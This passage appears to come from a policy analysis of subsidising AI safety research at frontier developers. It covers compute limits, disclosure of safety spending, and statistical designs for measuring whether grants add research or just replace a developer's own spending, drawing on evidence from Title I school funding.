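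Westover and Sheffield, who drafted a definition of capability work for such limits, treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a rule meant to slow a whole company but riskier for a small safety grant, because a researcher can sometimes find a better training method with only a handful of chips. Compute limits therefore work best for projects that need large experiments.

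### Public reports of safety spending

Public reporting lets outsiders notice if a developer cuts its safety budget, which may make the developer hesitate but does not prevent the cut. To be useful, reports have to start well before the award. Anthropic has published one week's figures and plans to give embedded evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor such measurements. According to Wheatley, it also published its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

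People can still misunderstand or dispute what a compute figure covers. The 12 percent figure in Anthropic's disclosure is the share of research compute used by AI-led work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but it is easy to misread as safety's share of that work. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute led to a more serious dispute. After critics complained about how little the Superalignment team had received, OpenAI said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company.

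A complete spending report can still hide whether a subsidy replaced existing spending. A 2005 brief by the education research group CRPE found that typical school district accounts did not use real costs, which could conceal breaches of the non-supplanting rule. An AI developer could do something similar by giving its safety team old chips and counting an hour on them as equal to an hour on new ones.

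Outsiders have tried to estimate developers' safety work without internal data. One analyst had a language model sort the titles of hundreds of blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen markedly. But the share may have fallen only because Anthropic's product teams started publishing more. Titles are a poor substitute for budgets, particularly because a developer can easily change what it publishes.

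False reports are also less likely if they carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen recommend putting compute figures in the safety framework that a developer files under California's SB 53 law, and later in its financial disclosures. The developer would lose some secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. A safety funder should negotiate at least those rights, and preferably also the right to publish the developer's total safety spending.

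### Comparing applicants near the funding line

A programme may fail to reduce risk because the research it funded was poor or because it added no research. Gordon raised this problem about Title I, where evaluators repeatedly found that pupils had gained little without checking whether their schools had received any extra resources. A safety funder should likewise find out how much research it added before judging the results.

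If reviewers score every application, the funder can use Howell's method and compare the amount of safety research later done by groups just above the funding line with the amount done by groups just below it.

The method needs a lot of applicants. Suppose 20 groups sit close to the line on each side, each grant pays for two researcher-years of work, and the safety work each group does over the period has a standard deviation of five researcher-years. The difference between the two sets has a margin of error of about 3.1 researcher-years, so the funder could not tell whether a grant added two researcher-years of safety work or none. It would need about 98 groups on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the two-year effect. The Alignment Project made only 60 awards in total. Even with 7,000 districts, Gordon's first-year estimate of 98 cents had a margin of error of about 80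 cents.

Rejected groups may also find another funder. The comparison would then show little effect on the applicants, even if the first funder's grant had freed the other funder's money for another project. The comparison would also miss any cuts a developer makes to its own research after reading the winners' papers. The method can show whether grants add research at the groups that receive them, but it cannot measure k for the whole field. It also cannot be used on frontier developers themselves, because there are too few of them to compare those on either side of a line.

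### Staggering the awards

A funder can instead give every recipient the same support at different times and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Cascio and colleagues used a related approach, combining the date Title I began with differences in how much money it brought to each district. Choosing the order by lot makes the comparison fairer, because the funder can't start with the developers whose safety teams were about to grow.

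Suppose six developers take part, and the funder randomly picks three to receive compute now, while the other three receive it a year later. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so even if the grants did nothing, the three developers with the largest increases in safety research would all be in the early group one time in 20. With five developers and a single early grant, the early recipient would show the largest increase by chance one time in five, so even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence.

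Developers waiting for chips may put off their own safety projects until the chips arrive, which would make the early grants look more effective than they are. They can also read what the early recipients publish and cut back their own safety research in response.

Events can affect one developer more than another. When OpenAI added its costly monitoring in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need for a pause in training like OpenAI's. If OpenAI had received a safety grant that July while Anthropic was still waiting for one, an evaluator who counted monitoring as safety research could have credited the grant with the whole increase.

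When a developer is growing fast, a small percentage error in forecasting its safety research can be large compared with the subsidy. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Suppose a developer's safety research would have grown from 60 units to 120 in six months without help. If the evaluator's forecast of the 120 is off by 10 percent, the error is 12 units, more than half of a 20-unit gift.

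The result can also depend on how long the study runs. After one year, Gordon would have concluded that Title I money stayed in schools, but after three years that almost none of it did. Developers can change their budgets faster than school districts, so a year may be long enough to see most of their response to a subsidy. A three-year study would give a firmer answer, but it might come too late for the funder to use.

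### Following a developer's disclosed share

With only one developer, the funder can only compare that developer's own figures before and after the award. Comparing safety's share of research compute instead of the amount removes much of the effect of growth, but it requires precise measurement. If the developer has 1,000 units of research compute and its reported share could be wrong by one percentage point, the error is 10 units. For a gift of 20 units, that error would shift the estimate of k by 0.5, which could make a good grant look doubtful. Monthly reports would average out random errors, but they would not correct a classifier that always counts the same kind of capability work as safety.

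The share may also have been changing before the grant. If a developer's safety share had been falling by half a point every quarter and then held steady after a grant, the developer has probably done more safety research because of the grant, but comparing only the quarters just before and after the grant would show no effect. A year of earlier figures would show the trend.

A funder could get better evidence by having the developer give an independent auditor its planned safety budget before it learns whether it will receive the grant. The auditor would later compare the plan with what the developer spent. If the developer planned to spend 60 units and spent 45 of its own after receiving 20, the grant added 5 units and k was 0.75. A developer that expects this test has a reason to submit a low plan, so the auditor should ask for the budget managers already use to assign staff and chips.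 If that budget were too low, teams would run short of both.
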